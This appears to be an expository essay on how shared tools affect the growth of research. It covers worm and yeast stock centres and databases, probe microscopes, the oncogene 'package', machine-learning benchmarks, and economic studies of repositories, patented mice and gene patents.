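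### A newsletter, a stock centre and two databases

In 1975 Bob Edgar started the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*, where researchers reported results before publication, much as fly researchers did in their own newsletter. Worm researchers also agreed on a system for naming genes and mutations, in which each laboratory's letters show which mutations came from it. In *mec-7(e1506)*, for example, *mec-7* is the gene and *e1506* is mutation number 1506 from Brenner's old laboratory, whose letter is *e*.

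The Caenorhabditis Genetics Center, the worm's main stock centre, opened in 1979 at the University of Missouri with money from the US National Institute on Aging. It filled 15 requests for strains in its first year. It moved to the University of Minnesota in 1992 and now fills about 30,000 requests a year from a frozen collection of more than 27,000 strains. Horvitz's laboratory contributed 917 of these strains, and other researchers have requested them more than 40,830 times, or about 45 times per strain. Because the centre handled those requests, Horvitz's students had much more time for research.

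Four full-time and two part-time employees run the collection, so each looks after several times as many strains as a stock keeper at the fly centre in Bloomington. Freezing the strains probably explains much of the difference. It also lets the staff keep old mutants that nobody has ordered for years.

Staff at the Caenorhabditis Genetics Center check that each strain matches its described appearance before they post it, but they do not test its DNA. The centre asks users to report any strain that seems wrong (*CGC FAQ*, 2026). Once one laboratory reports a mistake, the centre can correct it for everyone, but until then every laboratory that orders the strain receives the same faulty one.

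WormBase grew out of ACeDB, a database built for the genome project, and has had its present name since 2000. Its curators read new papers and link each gene to its mutants, the cells where it is active, and the published experiments. WormAtlas, started in 1998, covers anatomy. These two resources and the stock centre can save a beginner months of work. A cancer researcher who suspects that a human gene is involved in the disease can find its worm relative in WormBase, order a mutant from the stock centre in Minnesota, and use WormAtlas to identify the affected cells. More than 4,100 laboratories have ordered strains in the past ten years, but only about 1,600 of them are registered worm laboratories.

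WormAtlas also holds the raw material behind the wiring diagram. White sent it eleven crates of prints, negatives, notes and uncut worms. Researchers have since reanalysed the old pictures and corrected and extended the diagram, which they could not have done from the 1986 paper alone.

### How much credit do these resources deserve?

Ambros and colleagues argue that the stock centre and the two databases made possible advances that would otherwise have taken decades, and that all worm research depends on these resources. They describe the field's growth in a way that resembles a takeoff, since "last year's discovery becomes the reagent for this year's discoveries".

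Six of the writers are Nobel laureates who know this history first-hand. But others run the stock centre, WormBase and WormAtlas, and the article argues for continued funding of all three. The stock centre's director, Ann Rougvie, organised the article, according to the University of Minnesota's *An elegans solution* (2025). The figures on strains and requests are still useful, but the claim that the discoveries depended on the resources needs other evidence.

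Part of that claim doesn't fit the dates. The worm discoveries behind the four Nobel prizes were the cell-death genes, the use of a glowing jellyfish protein to mark cells (1994), microRNA (1993) and RNA interference (1998), in which double-stranded RNA silences a matching gene. WormAtlas began in 1998 and WormBase, under that name, in 2000, so they can have contributed little or nothing to the original discoveries. Their predecessors may have helped, particularly the online genome map, and the databases surely sped up follow-on research. The stock centre is old enough to have helped with most of these discoveries, and the RNA interference researchers did use its strains. But laboratories could also have obtained strains from one another, though more slowly.

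### How yeast researchers came to share a cell

Baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, is single-celled, but it keeps its chromosomes in a nucleus, as animal cells do. Geneticists can grow it with either one or two sets of chromosomes. A mutation shows at once in cells with one set because there is no second copy to hide it. Geneticists can also mate two mutants to test whether their mutations lie in the same gene.

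The most widely shared yeast strain, S288C, came from crosses that Robert Mortimer made in the 1950s. Most of its ancestry goes back to a yeast from a rotting fig in California. Geneticists liked it partly because its cells do not clump together, which makes them easy to count and spread on plates. But a defective gene stops S288C from growing in the long filaments that many other yeasts form. Researchers studying filaments had to use another strain, so yeast laboratories never standardised as fully as worm laboratories.

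In 1970 Gerald Fink and Fred Sherman began teaching a summer course in yeast genetics at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Students crossed strains, separated the four spores that a yeast cell forms, and learned to interpret the results. Many were already trained in molecular biology or in the genetics of bacteria and phages. They went home with working methods and a manual, and some started their own yeast laboratories. The course trained yeast researchers roughly as a stay in Brenner's laboratory trained worm researchers, but it could take a new class every summer.

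Yeast became far more useful when researchers learned to change chosen genes. In 1978 Fink and his colleagues Albert Hinnen and James Hicks showed that yeast cells would take up DNA and build it into a chromosome. Yeast usually inserts such DNA where the sequence matches, so a researcher can make a piece whose ends match the DNA on either side of a gene, with something else in the middle. The cell swaps this piece in and loses the gene. A yeast geneticist could therefore choose a gene and delete it to see what happened, while Brenner had to damage worm genes at random and then find out which ones he had changed.

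Some 600 scientists in Europe, North America and Japan divided up the yeast chromosomes and finished sequencing the genome in 1996. It has about 12 million letters of DNA and roughly 6,000 genes, and was the first complete genome of an organism whose cells have a nucleus. The *Saccharomyces* Genome Database, which began in David Botstein's laboratory at Stanford in the early 1990s, became the place to look up these genes. It also keeps their names unique, and a researcher who works out what a gene does can reserve a name for twelve months while preparing the paper.

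### How the deletion collection works

The yeast genome sequence revealed thousands of genes whose function nobody knew. An international consortium set out to delete every gene, one per strain, and completed the collection of strains in 2002. It covers about 96 per cent of the genes known at the time. Yeast cannot survive without nearly a fifth of these genes, so for those the consortium used strains with two sets of chromosomes and deleted only one of the two copies.

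The consortium replaced each deleted gene with a drug-resistance gene and two barcodes. A barcode is a stretch of 20 DNA letters that occurs in only one strain. The DNA next to the barcodes is the same in every strain, so one chemical reaction can copy all the barcodes in a mixture of strains.

To find out which genes help yeast survive in salt, a laboratory would go through these steps:

1. Mix thousands of deletion strains in one flask and set aside a sample.
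2. Grow the rest in salty broth for about 20 doublings, then take a second sample.
3. Copy the barcodes from both samples and measure how common each one is.
4. Look for strains whose share has fallen, since they lack a gene that helps in salt.

Suppose one strain makes up 200 of every million cells at the start and 50 of every million at the end. Its share has fallen to a quarter, so it has doubled two fewer times than a typical strain. It doubled 18 times instead of 20, so it grew at about 90 per cent of the normal speed. A difference this small would be hard to see in separate dishes.

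A second laboratory can order the same collection and repeat the experiment with an antifungal drug instead of salt. Because both laboratories tested the same deletions under the same gene names, a third can combine their results in one table, with a row for each gene and a column for each condition. If two deletions slow growth in the same ten conditions out of fifty, the missing genes probably work together. Neither of the first two laboratories could have seen this pattern alone, and each new condition makes the existing data more informative. By 2014, Guri Giaever, who helped build the collection, and Corey Nislow had counted more than a thousand such genome-wide screens.

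Results from different laboratories combine well only if their strains are genetically the same. In 2010, Robin Dowell and colleagues deleted genes in a second laboratory strain, compared it with S288C, and found 57 genes that were essential in one strain but not in the other. Some of the collection's own strains also have hidden faults. In 2000, Timothy Hughes and colleagues found that about 8 per cent of the deletion mutants they examined had an abnormal number of copies of a chromosome or part of one, which can make up for the missing gene. Two laboratories that test the same faulty strain may get the same wrong result, so researchers need to check a surprising result in a freshly made mutant.

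### Who pays for the databases?

The databases need curators every year, and public grants provide most of the money. By 2024, WormBase's funding had fallen to less than half its 2010 level, even before adjusting for inflation, according to Sternberg, Van Auken and colleagues in *WormBase 2024* (2024). WormBase (2025) then announced that its next release would be its last. That release came out on 27 November 2025, and the site is now an archive. Curators add new worm data to the Alliance of Genome Resources, a joint database founded in 2016 for yeast, worms, flies, zebrafish, mice and rats.

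The yeast database is also moving to the Alliance. In the Saccharomyces Genome Database's *SGD Newsletter, December 2025* (2025), its managers blamed NIH cuts for their shortage of money and called donations "critical". In May 2026, the Saccharomyces Genome Database (2026) reported that PomBase, which serves researchers who study a different yeast, had failed to win a British grant and was heading for closure. PomBase's three employees all depend on grants, so their expertise would be lost if the funding ended.

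FlyBase lost its main grant, worth nearly $2 million, in May 2025, when the Trump administration cancelled grants to Harvard University, as The Transmitter's *FlyBase funding squashed amid Harvard grant terminations* reports. By March 2026, the NIH had restored the money for the American teams but not for the curators in Cambridge, England, according to FlyBase (2026). These curators, who do much of the work of adding new results, now ask fly laboratories for £200, €200 or $250 a year per fly researcher and warn that the database will otherwise stop being updated. Voluntary payments have a poor record in this field, since the fly centre at Umeå relied partly on them before it closed.

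The worm stock centre looks steadier because it can charge for the strains it mails out. Academic users pay $30 a year plus $10 per strain, and companies pay $150 per strain. At $10 per strain, 30,000 requests a year would bring in about $300,000. NIH RePORTER's *Caenorhabditis Genetics Center*, a public grant record, lists a $409,770 award for 2024 and a current grant period ending on 28 February 2027. WormAtlas has moved from New York to the University of Illinois. The university's dean of libraries warned in *Sustaining Critical Life Science Resources* (University of Illinois Library, 2025) that maintaining large shared collections is as much at risk as basic science.

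A fall in papers after the database cuts would not show how much research depends on databases, because many laboratories are losing grants at the same time and either loss could be the cause.

### What came before the growth?

Worm and yeast researchers shared four kinds of things, and they did not all arrive together.

| What they shared | Worm | Yeast |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Training in Brenner's laboratory, from the late 1960s | Cold Spring Harbor course, from 1970 |
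| Materials | Brenner's strains; stock centre, 1979; DNA fragments, 1980s | S288C, 1950s; deletion collection, 2002 |
| Unpublished news | *Worm Breeder's Gazette*, 1975 | Personal contacts and meetings |
| Descriptions | Gene map, 1974; lineage, 1983; wiring, 1986; genome, 1998 | Gene maps, then the genome, 1996 |

Berk and colleagues counted 30 worm papers in 1980 and 1,136 in 2022, a doubling about every eight years. The training, the first strains, the gene map and the *Gazette* all came before nearly all of this growth, and the lineage came early in it. The stock centre also opened before most of the growth, but it received only 15 requests in its first year, so it is very unlikely to have been the main source of strains. WormBase and WormAtlas came too late to have triggered the takeoff, though they may have amplified it.

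Ellsworth Dougherty, the biologist who gave Brenner his first *C. elegans*, had proposed worms of this kind for genetics in 1948, but no large field followed in the next fifteen years, so the worm alone was not enough. Brenner added mutants, a map and trained people, but he also had a famous laboratory and steady funding from Britain's Medical Research Council. Because these all arrived together, we can't tell from the dates which one mattered most.

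Yeast researchers had the common strain and the course early on, and within a decade they could also replace genes. The genome sequence cannot have started the field's growth, because by the time it was finished the field was already large enough to put hundreds of scientists to work on it. The deletion collection came later still, and making it required both the genome sequence and gene replacement. The collection is better evidence that sharing can amplify research, because the thousand screens used the same strains and each could add to the others.

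## Do instruments and software spread as organisms do?

Researchers in many fields share an instrument, a technique or a program instead of an organism. These tools differ from flies and worms in four ways that affect how fast they spread: the cost of a copy, the skill a newcomer needs, whether one user's work improves the tool for others, and how results stay comparable.

### How early users built probe microscopes

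A probe microscope maps a surface with a fine tip instead of with light. Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer built the first one, the scanning tunnelling microscope, at IBM's Zurich laboratory in the early 1980s. Its tip sits within about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) of a sample that conducts electricity. When the microscope applies a voltage, some electrons cross the gap, an effect called tunnelling. The resulting current drops roughly tenfold if the gap widens by a tenth of a nanometre, so it is a sensitive measure of height. The tip scans the sample line by line, and a computer turns the measurements into a picture that can show single atoms.

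Because tunnelling works only on conducting samples, Binnig and Calvin Quate, a professor at Stanford, then invented the atomic force microscope in 1985–86. Its tip is on the end of a tiny flexible strip, which bends as the sample's atoms attract or repel the tip. In later versions, a laser beam bounces off the strip, and the movement of the reflected spot shows how far the strip has bent. This microscope also works on insulators and in liquids, so biologists can use it.

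The historian Cyrus Mody drew on interviews with more than 150 probe microscopists for *Instruments of Commerce and Knowledge* (2006). Binnig and Rohrer were looking for a way to examine thin films for an IBM supercomputer, but IBM cancelled the supercomputer before the microscope worked. To win support, they encouraged acquaintances at universities to build copies. Until 1986 every group built its own microscope. Experienced builders gave newcomers blueprints, software and the names of good suppliers, partly because they wanted more people to find uses for the instrument.

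Blueprints were not enough. Some of IBM's other groups took as long as outsiders to copy the Zurich microscope, almost two years. Builders also copied details without knowing the reason for them. IBM's groups damped vibrations with a rubber called Viton because it survives in a very high vacuum, and university groups kept using Viton in microscopes that worked in open air.

Builders also needed a way to tell whether a new microscope worked. At IBM and Bell Labs, a group had to show single silicon atoms before others took its instrument seriously. University groups that worked in air settled on graphite, partly because Union Carbide had plenty of slightly imperfect pieces to sell cheaply. Graphite worked much like a standard strain, since two groups that got different pictures of it could suspect their microscopes rather than their samples.

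The tips were harder to standardise. Paul Hansma's group in Santa Barbara, California, crushed pawnshop diamonds and glued the splinters to strips of foil with brushes made from their own eyebrow hairs. These tips could give superb pictures, but no two were alike, so researchers struggled to compare pictures from different tips. Quate's group learned to etch batches of nearly identical tips from silicon. By 1990 it was sending spares to other laboratories, sometimes in return for co-authorship.

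### What changed when companies sold microscopes

The first microscopes for sale were more like kits. One of Quate's students sold only the part that held and moved the tip, and buyers built the electronics themselves. IBM made complete microscopes for its own staff, but young researchers there rebuilt large parts of them to prove their skill to their managers.

Virgil Elings, a physicist at Santa Barbara, wanted to sell microscopes to people who did not want to build their own. He and his son made a prototype from Hansma's plans and entered it in a school science fair, where it came last because the judges believed that "you can't see atoms". Elings's company, Digital Instruments, advertised in 1990 that it had sold more than 300 microscopes in its first three years, at $25,000 to $35,000 each. Buyers no longer had to know anyone in the field, because they could phone the company and have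 a microscope delivered by courier.

Many of these buyers had an instrument before anyone knew how to interpret its pictures. Researchers using tunnelling microscopes in open air published images that seemed to show DNA. By 1992 the field had concluded that many of these images were wrong, and that the contrast in air did not come from tunnelling. Mody adds, in a dissertation on the field, that manufacturers helped settle the dispute. Most people who had worked in air then switched to atomic force microscopes.

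Users had done much to improve the early instruments. Christoph Gerber, another inventor of the atomic force microscope, recalled in an American Physical Society article that his group had wanted only to see atoms on surfaces that don't conduct. Other researchers turned the device into today's versatile instrument. Digital Instruments later hid the workings of its microscopes and refused to make custom versions. Stuart Lindsay, a physicist who wanted one adapted for electrochemistry and biology, had to found his own company to make the attachments. Commercial sales mainly reduced the number of users who could improve the tool. They did not stop user improvements altogether, since Hansma's reached more people through Digital Instruments than they would have through blueprints.

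Probe microscopy was growing before companies sold finished microscopes. By 1986 it was filling lecture rooms at physics meetings, and Binnig and Rohrer had won a Nobel Prize. The companies therefore amplified growth that had already begun. In *Instrumental Community* (2011), Mody argues that the microscope alone cannot explain how nanotechnology took off, and he credits the community that its users formed. His interviews show clearly how people passed on the skill, but he has no comparison with a similar instrument whose inventors kept it to themselves, so the size of the community's effect remains unknown. A sudden fall in an instrument's price makes a better test, and Microsoft's Kinect, a cheap depth-sensing camera that researchers adopted, comes close to one.

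### A theory that came with its techniques

A new microscope does not give its owner a research question. The sociologist Joan Fujimura, in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), described a case in which researchers received a question and the means to answer it together. She called this combination of a theory and standard techniques a standardized package. Morgan's group had distributed something similar, since its flies came with crossing methods and a theory of how genes are arranged.

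The techniques in Fujimura's case were recombinant DNA methods, which join DNA from different species. Biologists can, for example, put a human gene into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. The theory was that cancer begins when certain normal genes become oncogenes, which are genes that cause cancer.

In the mid-1970s only specialists could use these methods, but by about 1980 they were routine. Walter Gilbert, who helped invent a way of reading DNA, tested how hard the method was to learn by giving a gene to a student who had never tried it. The student read about 1,000 letters in seven months. A laboratory manual came out in 1982, companies sold the enzymes, and by 1986 machines could do much of the reading. Oncogene researchers also gave away probes, pieces of DNA that stick to a particular gene and show where it is. One laboratory had a technician sending them out full time until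 it handed its stocks to a non-profit collection, which charged only for upkeep and postage.

Fujimura calls a problem "doable" if a laboratory can tackle it with available techniques, has or can easily get the resources, and can expect funders and colleagues to care about the answer. One of the researchers she describes had long studied how radiation makes cells cancerous. The oncogene theory raised the new questions of whether radiation alters or moves one of the suspected genes and whether it helps a virus insert a cancer gene into the cell's DNA. A student learned the methods in a nearby laboratory and brought them back. The group needed the theory to know which of thousands of genes to examine, and the methods to examine them.

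The NIH listed 54 oncogene projects in 1983 and 648 in 1987, while their funding rose from $5.5 million to $103.2 million. The NIH introduced the category only in 1983, so part of the rise may come from relabelled projects. The National Cancer Institute had also spent almost $1 billion on a search for cancer viruses, and its director used the oncogene theory to defend that spending. *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* (Scheffler and Aviles, 2022) traces the theory to the institute's virus programmes.

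The government therefore paid for much of the groundwork as well as the later growth. The package's main effect was probably to let many more laboratories use the new money quickly. Fujimura thought that by 1984 people were joining mainly because others had joined. A senior scientist complained to her that young researchers added small pieces to a "well-plowed field" because they needed fast results to win grants. Such growth is a takeoff only if the results keep raising new questions, which we can't tell from the number of projects.

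### Shared data, scored challenges and open code

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces the field's way of testing these programs to the "Common Task Framework", which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, adopted in the late 1980s. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), the framework has three main parts: a public set of labelled examples, a group of competitors, and a referee who scores their entries. The referee uses examples the competitors have not seen, so a program can't win by memorising.

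In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) argues that the field sped up in the 2010s because researchers added open code to shared data and scored challenges. He calls the result "frictionless reproducibility": anyone can rerun another team's experiment within minutes. A researcher can download the best program so far, change one part and see at once whether the score improves. If it does, everyone else can start from the improved version.

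Donoho supports this with three situations in which one ingredient is missing. In the Netflix Challenge, a $1 million contest that ended in 2009, competitors shared data and a score but generally not their code, so they could see who was ahead but couldn't build on the winner's work. In much clinical research, patient records are private, so outsiders can't test a rival method on the same data. Researchers who share data and code but have no agreed task lack a common measure of improvement. Donoho says progress seems slower in all three situations, but he doesn't measure it.

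His historical example is ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs used in a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017. AlexNet, a neural network with eight layers and about 60 million weights, won in 2012 with an error rate of about 15 per cent, against about 26 per cent for the runner-up. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats this result as the widely acknowledged start of the shift to deep learning, the use of networks with many layers.

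Many researchers had distrusted such networks, and the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that the field might have taken many more years to accept them without benchmarks such as ImageNet. Bateson had to visit Morgan's laboratory before he conceded anything to the chromosome theory, whereas AlexNet's results could persuade sceptics without a visit because they already knew the benchmark.

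Donoho goes further and argues that AlexNet itself was replaceable. Later work found that quite different designs could have matched its 2012 score, and he thinks any winner would have attracted the same investment and improved in the same way. This second claim is doubtful, because a design that matched AlexNet's score in one contest might not have kept improving for another decade.

### Did sharing or computing power do more?

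Gelman (2024), in *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning*, notes that people usually credit new algorithms, large datasets and fast parallel computing. He agrees that sharing helped, but thinks it partly spread ideas that "would have been developed anyway". AlexNet depended on cheap computing, since its makers trained it on two graphics chips designed for video games. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) shows that growth in the computation used to train 121 leading systems accelerated around 2010.

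Donoho accepts that companies spent billions on computing and hired thousands of researchers. He calls this strategy "brutal scaling" and points out that, on many tasks, each tenfold increase in resources brings a gain similar to or smaller than the last. If the first tenfold increase raised accuracy from 80 to 83 per cent, for example, the next three points would take at least another tenfold increase.

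We can't separate the two explanations by date, because open code, cheap chips and heavy investment all arrived within a few years. Older contests are more useful evidence. Donoho describes decades of progress in recognising speech, faces and fingerprints before deep learning and its huge budgets, which suggests that shared tests can produce steady gains without either. Teams that predict protein shapes have also held open contests since 1994. By Donoho's account, they shared data and code and improved gradually until the company DeepMind won with "overwhelming computational resources". This contest fits a mixed explanation better than Donoho's view of it as a success for sharing, because the open contest supplied the data and the test, and a rich laboratory then made the sudden advance.

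The two causes also reinforced each other. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch and Peterson's argument that benchmarks favoured deep learning because its scores rise reliably as models get bigger. Investors can see from a contest judged on accuracy alone which methods will improve with more computing. Sharing may therefore have been the main influence on where the money went, and that money then paid for much of the later progress.

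Donoho expected open researchers to overtake closed laboratories soon. At the end of 2026, the strongest AI models still come from companies that do not release them, although the best open-weight models are only some months behind. So progress can continue without open code, at least in companies with plenty of money and years of earlier open research to draw on.

### The four points compared

| | Organisms | Instruments | Software and data |
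|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a copy | Free or cheap to order, but someone must maintain the stock | Months of building, or tens of thousands of dollars | Almost nothing, though running it may be expensive |
| Skill needed | Breeding, crossing and recognising mutants | High for builders, lower for buyers of finished machines | Low to rerun a program, higher to judge the result |
| Does one user's work help the rest? | Yes, through new mutants and map positions | Yes, most easily while designs are open | Yes, if users release their changes |
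| How results stay comparable | Standard strains and conditions | Reference samples and standard tips | Identical files and a common test |

The skill these tools required seems to have limited their spread more than their price did. Feynman diagrams, fly stocks and microscope blueprints cost little or nothing, yet they spread largely through people who already knew how to use them. By contrast, hundreds of buyers paid at least $25,000 for a microscope they did not have to build.

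Donoho saw the same preference among biologists who study gene activity in single cells. A program called Seurat spread through their field despite many alternatives, and he found it the easiest to apply to new data. A colleague first asked whether to trust it, and within a few meetings was warning that nobody would take their work seriously without it. Ease of use can evidently spread a tool before people have checked whether it is the best one.

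Software is the easiest of the three to copy, but a copy doesn't always work elsewhere. eLife's *Rebooting reproducibility* describes containers, which bundle a program with the other software it needs so that users with little skill can rerun an analysis. Repeating a study from scratch is much harder. In *The Hard Road to Reproducibility*, Barba recalls asking a student to replicate her group's simulations of flying snakes. The data and analysis were open and she expected few problems, but the work took three years.

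If thousands of researchers adjust their programs to do well on the same test photographs, scores can rise without the programs getting better at recognising new ones. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman raises this worry in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024). Machine learning researchers can check for the problem by using new test data, much as Morgan's group checked its theory against chromosomes under the microscope.

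## Does easier access to a tool cause more research?

Fly stocks, worm strains and probe microscopes all became easier to get as their fields grew. Easier access may have sped up the research, but people also make more effort to share tools that many others already want. For example, a stock centre that is short of money keeps the strains that researchers order often and discards the rest. If papers about the surviving strains are later cited more than papers about other strains, this may be because the centre kept strains that would have been studied more anyway.

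This effect, called selection, can be large. *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2011) studied papers on cells that ended up in the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), the world's largest repository of living cells and microbes. These papers received more than three times as many citations as similar papers in the same journals. But Furman and Stern estimated that the ATCC-linked papers would have received about twice as many citations as the similar papers even if the cells had never gone there.

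Economists count citations, the references later papers make to an earlier one, as a rough measure of follow-on research. The measure works better in biology than in many fields, because biology papers are short and usually cite the paper that introduced a material when they use it or build closely on that paper's findings.

### How to separate access from popularity

The cleanest test would be to choose by lottery which tools go into a repository. Without a lottery, economists look for cases where access changed for some tools but not others, for reasons unrelated to the tools' popularity, and analyze them with a method called difference-in-differences.

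Suppose that papers whose material became easier to get rise from 10 to 18 citations a year, while similar papers with no change in access rise from 10 to 12. The first group gained 8 and the second gained 2, so the estimated effect of easier access is 8 − 2 = 6 citations a year. Comparing each group with its own past removes lasting differences in quality between the groups. Subtracting the second group's gain removes the effect of anything that raised citations in both groups, such as a larger research budget. The groups don't have to start at the same level, so if the second group had gone from 4 to 6, the estimate would still be 6.

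Most of these studies report percentages instead. In the first example, citations grew to 1.8 times their old level in the group with access and to 1.2 times in the other group. Since 1.8 / 1.2 = 1.5, access raised citations by 50 per cent.

The method assumes that the two groups would have grown at similar rates if access had not changed. Nobody can check that directly, but economists can check whether the groups grew at similar rates before the change. If the first group was already growing faster, its subject was probably becoming more popular anyway.

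### What a repository changes

In 2004, Melina Fan was finishing a PhD in Boston and needed plasmids, small pieces of DNA that each carried a gene she wanted to study. According to Scudellari's *Sharing Made Easy*, Fan wrote to 20 laboratories and heard back from perhaps half. The plasmids took two to three months to arrive on average, and some carried the wrong gene. Fan later helped found Addgene, a non-profit repository that stores plasmids from many laboratories and mails them to researchers who request them.

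Unanswered letters most harm projects that need several materials at once. If a project needs five plasmids and each laboratory has a 50 per cent chance of replying, the chance of getting all five is about 3 per cent. A laboratory needs to deposit a plasmid in a repository only once, and rivals can then get it without relying on that laboratory's goodwill.

A repository can also check materials and keep them for decades. In the 1970s, biologists learned that a vigorous line of human cancer cells called HeLa had contaminated dozens of other widely used cell lines, which cast doubt on years of cancer research. Few laboratories have the equipment or the incentive to test every sample they send out. ATCC tests the identity of what it receives, while the worm stock centre checks identity only by appearance. ATCC also kept a bacterium from a Yellowstone hot spring that had no practical use when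 it arrived. More than 15 years after the bacterium was discovered, Kary Mullis used it to develop the polymerase chain reaction, now a standard way to copy DNA.

To measure the effect of moving cells to ATCC, Furman and Stern studied three cell collections that moved there because of events at the institutions that held them. The Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering ran into funding trouble in the early 1980s, and each gave up a collection. The third began moving in 1994, after Adi Gazdar, the scientist who ran it, changed jobs. Researchers could already get these cells from the smaller collections, so the moves improved existing access. Furman and Stern matched the 108 papers that described the cells with 108 similar papers and tracked citations to both groups until 2001.

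After the move, citations rose by between 57 and 135 per cent, depending on the statistical model. The increase grew from about 40 per cent in the first years to more than 125 per cent after ten, whereas citations to most papers decline within a few years. The number of institutions citing a paper for the first time roughly doubled. Citations rose by 70 per cent for papers in leading journals and 116 per cent for papers in lesser-known ones, according to MIT News' *How research goes viral*. Researchers may have trusted a little-known result more once they could get tested cells.

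Furman and Stern also roughly compared the cost of gaining citations by depositing materials with the cost of gaining them by funding new research. Depositing a material cost at most about $10,000. For a typical paper from a leading biology department, that would buy about 17 extra citations over five years, at roughly $600 each. A citation gained by funding new research cost about $2,900. The tenfold saving reported by MIT News applies to papers as heavily cited as the ones that moved. For more ordinary papers, the saving was about threefold to fivefold.

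Citations to the 108 papers showed no clear rise before the move, apart from a slight and uncertain one two to three years earlier. A more serious weakness is that 102 of the papers described cells that moved within a few years of each other, mostly cells for studying tumours. Money and researchers also poured into the oncogene theory of cancer in the early 1980s. The comparison papers came from the same journals and covered related subjects, which should remove some of this influx's effect on citations, but perhaps not all of it.

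Even so, this is much better evidence than a repository's order records, because the cells stayed the same and only their holder changed. It supports the view that repositories amplify existing research, because researchers were already using the cells before ATCC had them.

### Who comes when access gets easier?

A rise in citations could come from the same laboratories doing more of the same work. A dispute over patented mice let economists check whether new researchers also joined in.

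Geneticists developed several ways to engineer mice in the 1980s. Knock-out mice lack a chosen gene, and Onco mice carry an added gene that makes them prone to diseases such as cancer. A third method, Cre-lox, let geneticists switch off a gene in only one organ. The chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on Onco and Cre-lox mice. It required academic users to report their progress every year, limited their freedom to pass mice on, and claimed a share of any resulting commercial product.

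Many scientists objected. In 1992 the director of the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, the largest non-profit supplier of research mice, announced that it would distribute Onco mice without DuPont's licence. Users of those mice still risked a lawsuit, particularly if their work had a commercial application. Cre-lox mice remained hard to get. The NIH then negotiated agreements with DuPont that let academics use the mice on simple terms without paying royalties. The agreement for Cre-lox came in July 1998 and the one for Onco in July 1999.

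*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) found that the agreements brought in new researchers and more varied research. A 2009 version, whose figures may differ somewhat from the final ones, followed citations to 2,171 papers that each introduced a new mouse. The agreements covered 130 of these mice, 28 of them Cre-lox and 102 Onco. The rest were knock-out mice and mice with natural mutations, which researchers could already get freely.

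| Citations to papers on the newly opened mice | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| All citations | +30% |
| First three years after a two-year transition | +22% |
| Later years | +43% |
| From senior authors who had not cited the mouse before | +38% |
| From senior authors who had | +13%, possibly chance |
| Subject keywords new to work on that mouse | +26% |
| Subject keywords already in use | −7%, possibly chance |

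After the Cre-lox agreement, citations in basic research journals rose by 120 per cent and those in applied journals did not change. After the Onco agreement, applied citations rose by 57 per cent and basic ones did not clearly change. This fits the old restrictions, since basic researchers had already been able to get Onco mice but not Cre-lox mice. A general boom in mouse genetics is unlikely to have produced these opposite patterns, so this result is more convincing than the 30 per cent average, although the Cre-lox finding is based on only 28 papers.

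The timing of the agreements was not entirely random, because scientists had lobbied for them for years and may have pressed harder as demand grew. Murray and colleagues found no significant rise in citations before the agreements, but their year-by-year estimates are imprecise because they are based on so few papers.

In the final version of their work, Murray and colleagues found that greater openness did not reduce the creation of new research mice. For mice, this is evidence against the argument, made by defenders of strict patents, that fewer people would invent research tools without them. But university scientists made many of these mice and had reasons other than patents to do so, so the result may not apply to tools that only companies would develop.

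Economists used the launch of Microsoft's Kinect camera as a similar test outside biology. The Kinect went on sale for video games in November 2010, and hobbyists soon got it to work with ordinary computers. This gave researchers a cheap way to track a moving body, which had required costly equipment and special expertise. Florenta Teodoridis (2018), in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, found that specialists from other areas then joined teams working on motion sensing. Jeffrey Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, found that researchers produced more and moved further from their earlier subjects. The change was larger among people who had not worked on motion sensing before.

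The Kinect results are similar to the mouse results for newcomers. They are less clear evidence of the effect of easier access, because the Kinect also automated work that researchers had previously done themselves. Some of the growth may have come from having a better tool.

### Why some restrictions matter more than others

If DuPont's patents held research back, patents on human genes may have done the same. The evidence on gene patents looks contradictory at first.

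Around 2000, the company Celera raced the public Human Genome Project to read human DNA. Celera sold access to its data and restricted how others could use them. The restrictions on each gene lasted up to two years, until the public project had read it too. Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared genes that Celera had held with other genes and estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

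Bhaven Sampat and Williams (2019) then studied patents in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* They compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are stricter than others, so approval depends partly on which examiner reads the application. This comes close to assigning patents at random. They found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research or products. Patented genes had attracted more interest even before the patents, so simply comparing patented and unpatented genes would have made patents seem to encourage research.

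The two findings are consistent if research depends on whether researchers can get and use the material in practice. A patent has to describe the invention publicly, so anyone could read a patented gene's sequence. Celera, however, controlled the data itself, so researchers who did not accept its terms had to wait for the public version. Patent holders also differ in how strictly they enforce their patents against academics. Aghion (2010) points out in *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* that the University of Utah never enforced its patent on knock-out mice against academic researchers, whereas DuPont enforced its Cre-lox patent. Citations to Cre-lox papers rose by 47 per cent after DuPont relaxed its terms.

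An average effect near zero doesn't rule out harm in particular cases. A few strictly enforced gene patents could have blocked work without noticeably changing an average taken over thousands of patents. The average is also weak evidence about a tool that a whole field depends on, where one owner's terms would affect everyone.

### When protein structures became free

Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape helps explain what it does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, DeepMind, the company that had won the protein-folding contest, released its program AlphaFold2 and a free public database of about 365,000 predicted structures. A year later the database covered more than 200 million proteins.

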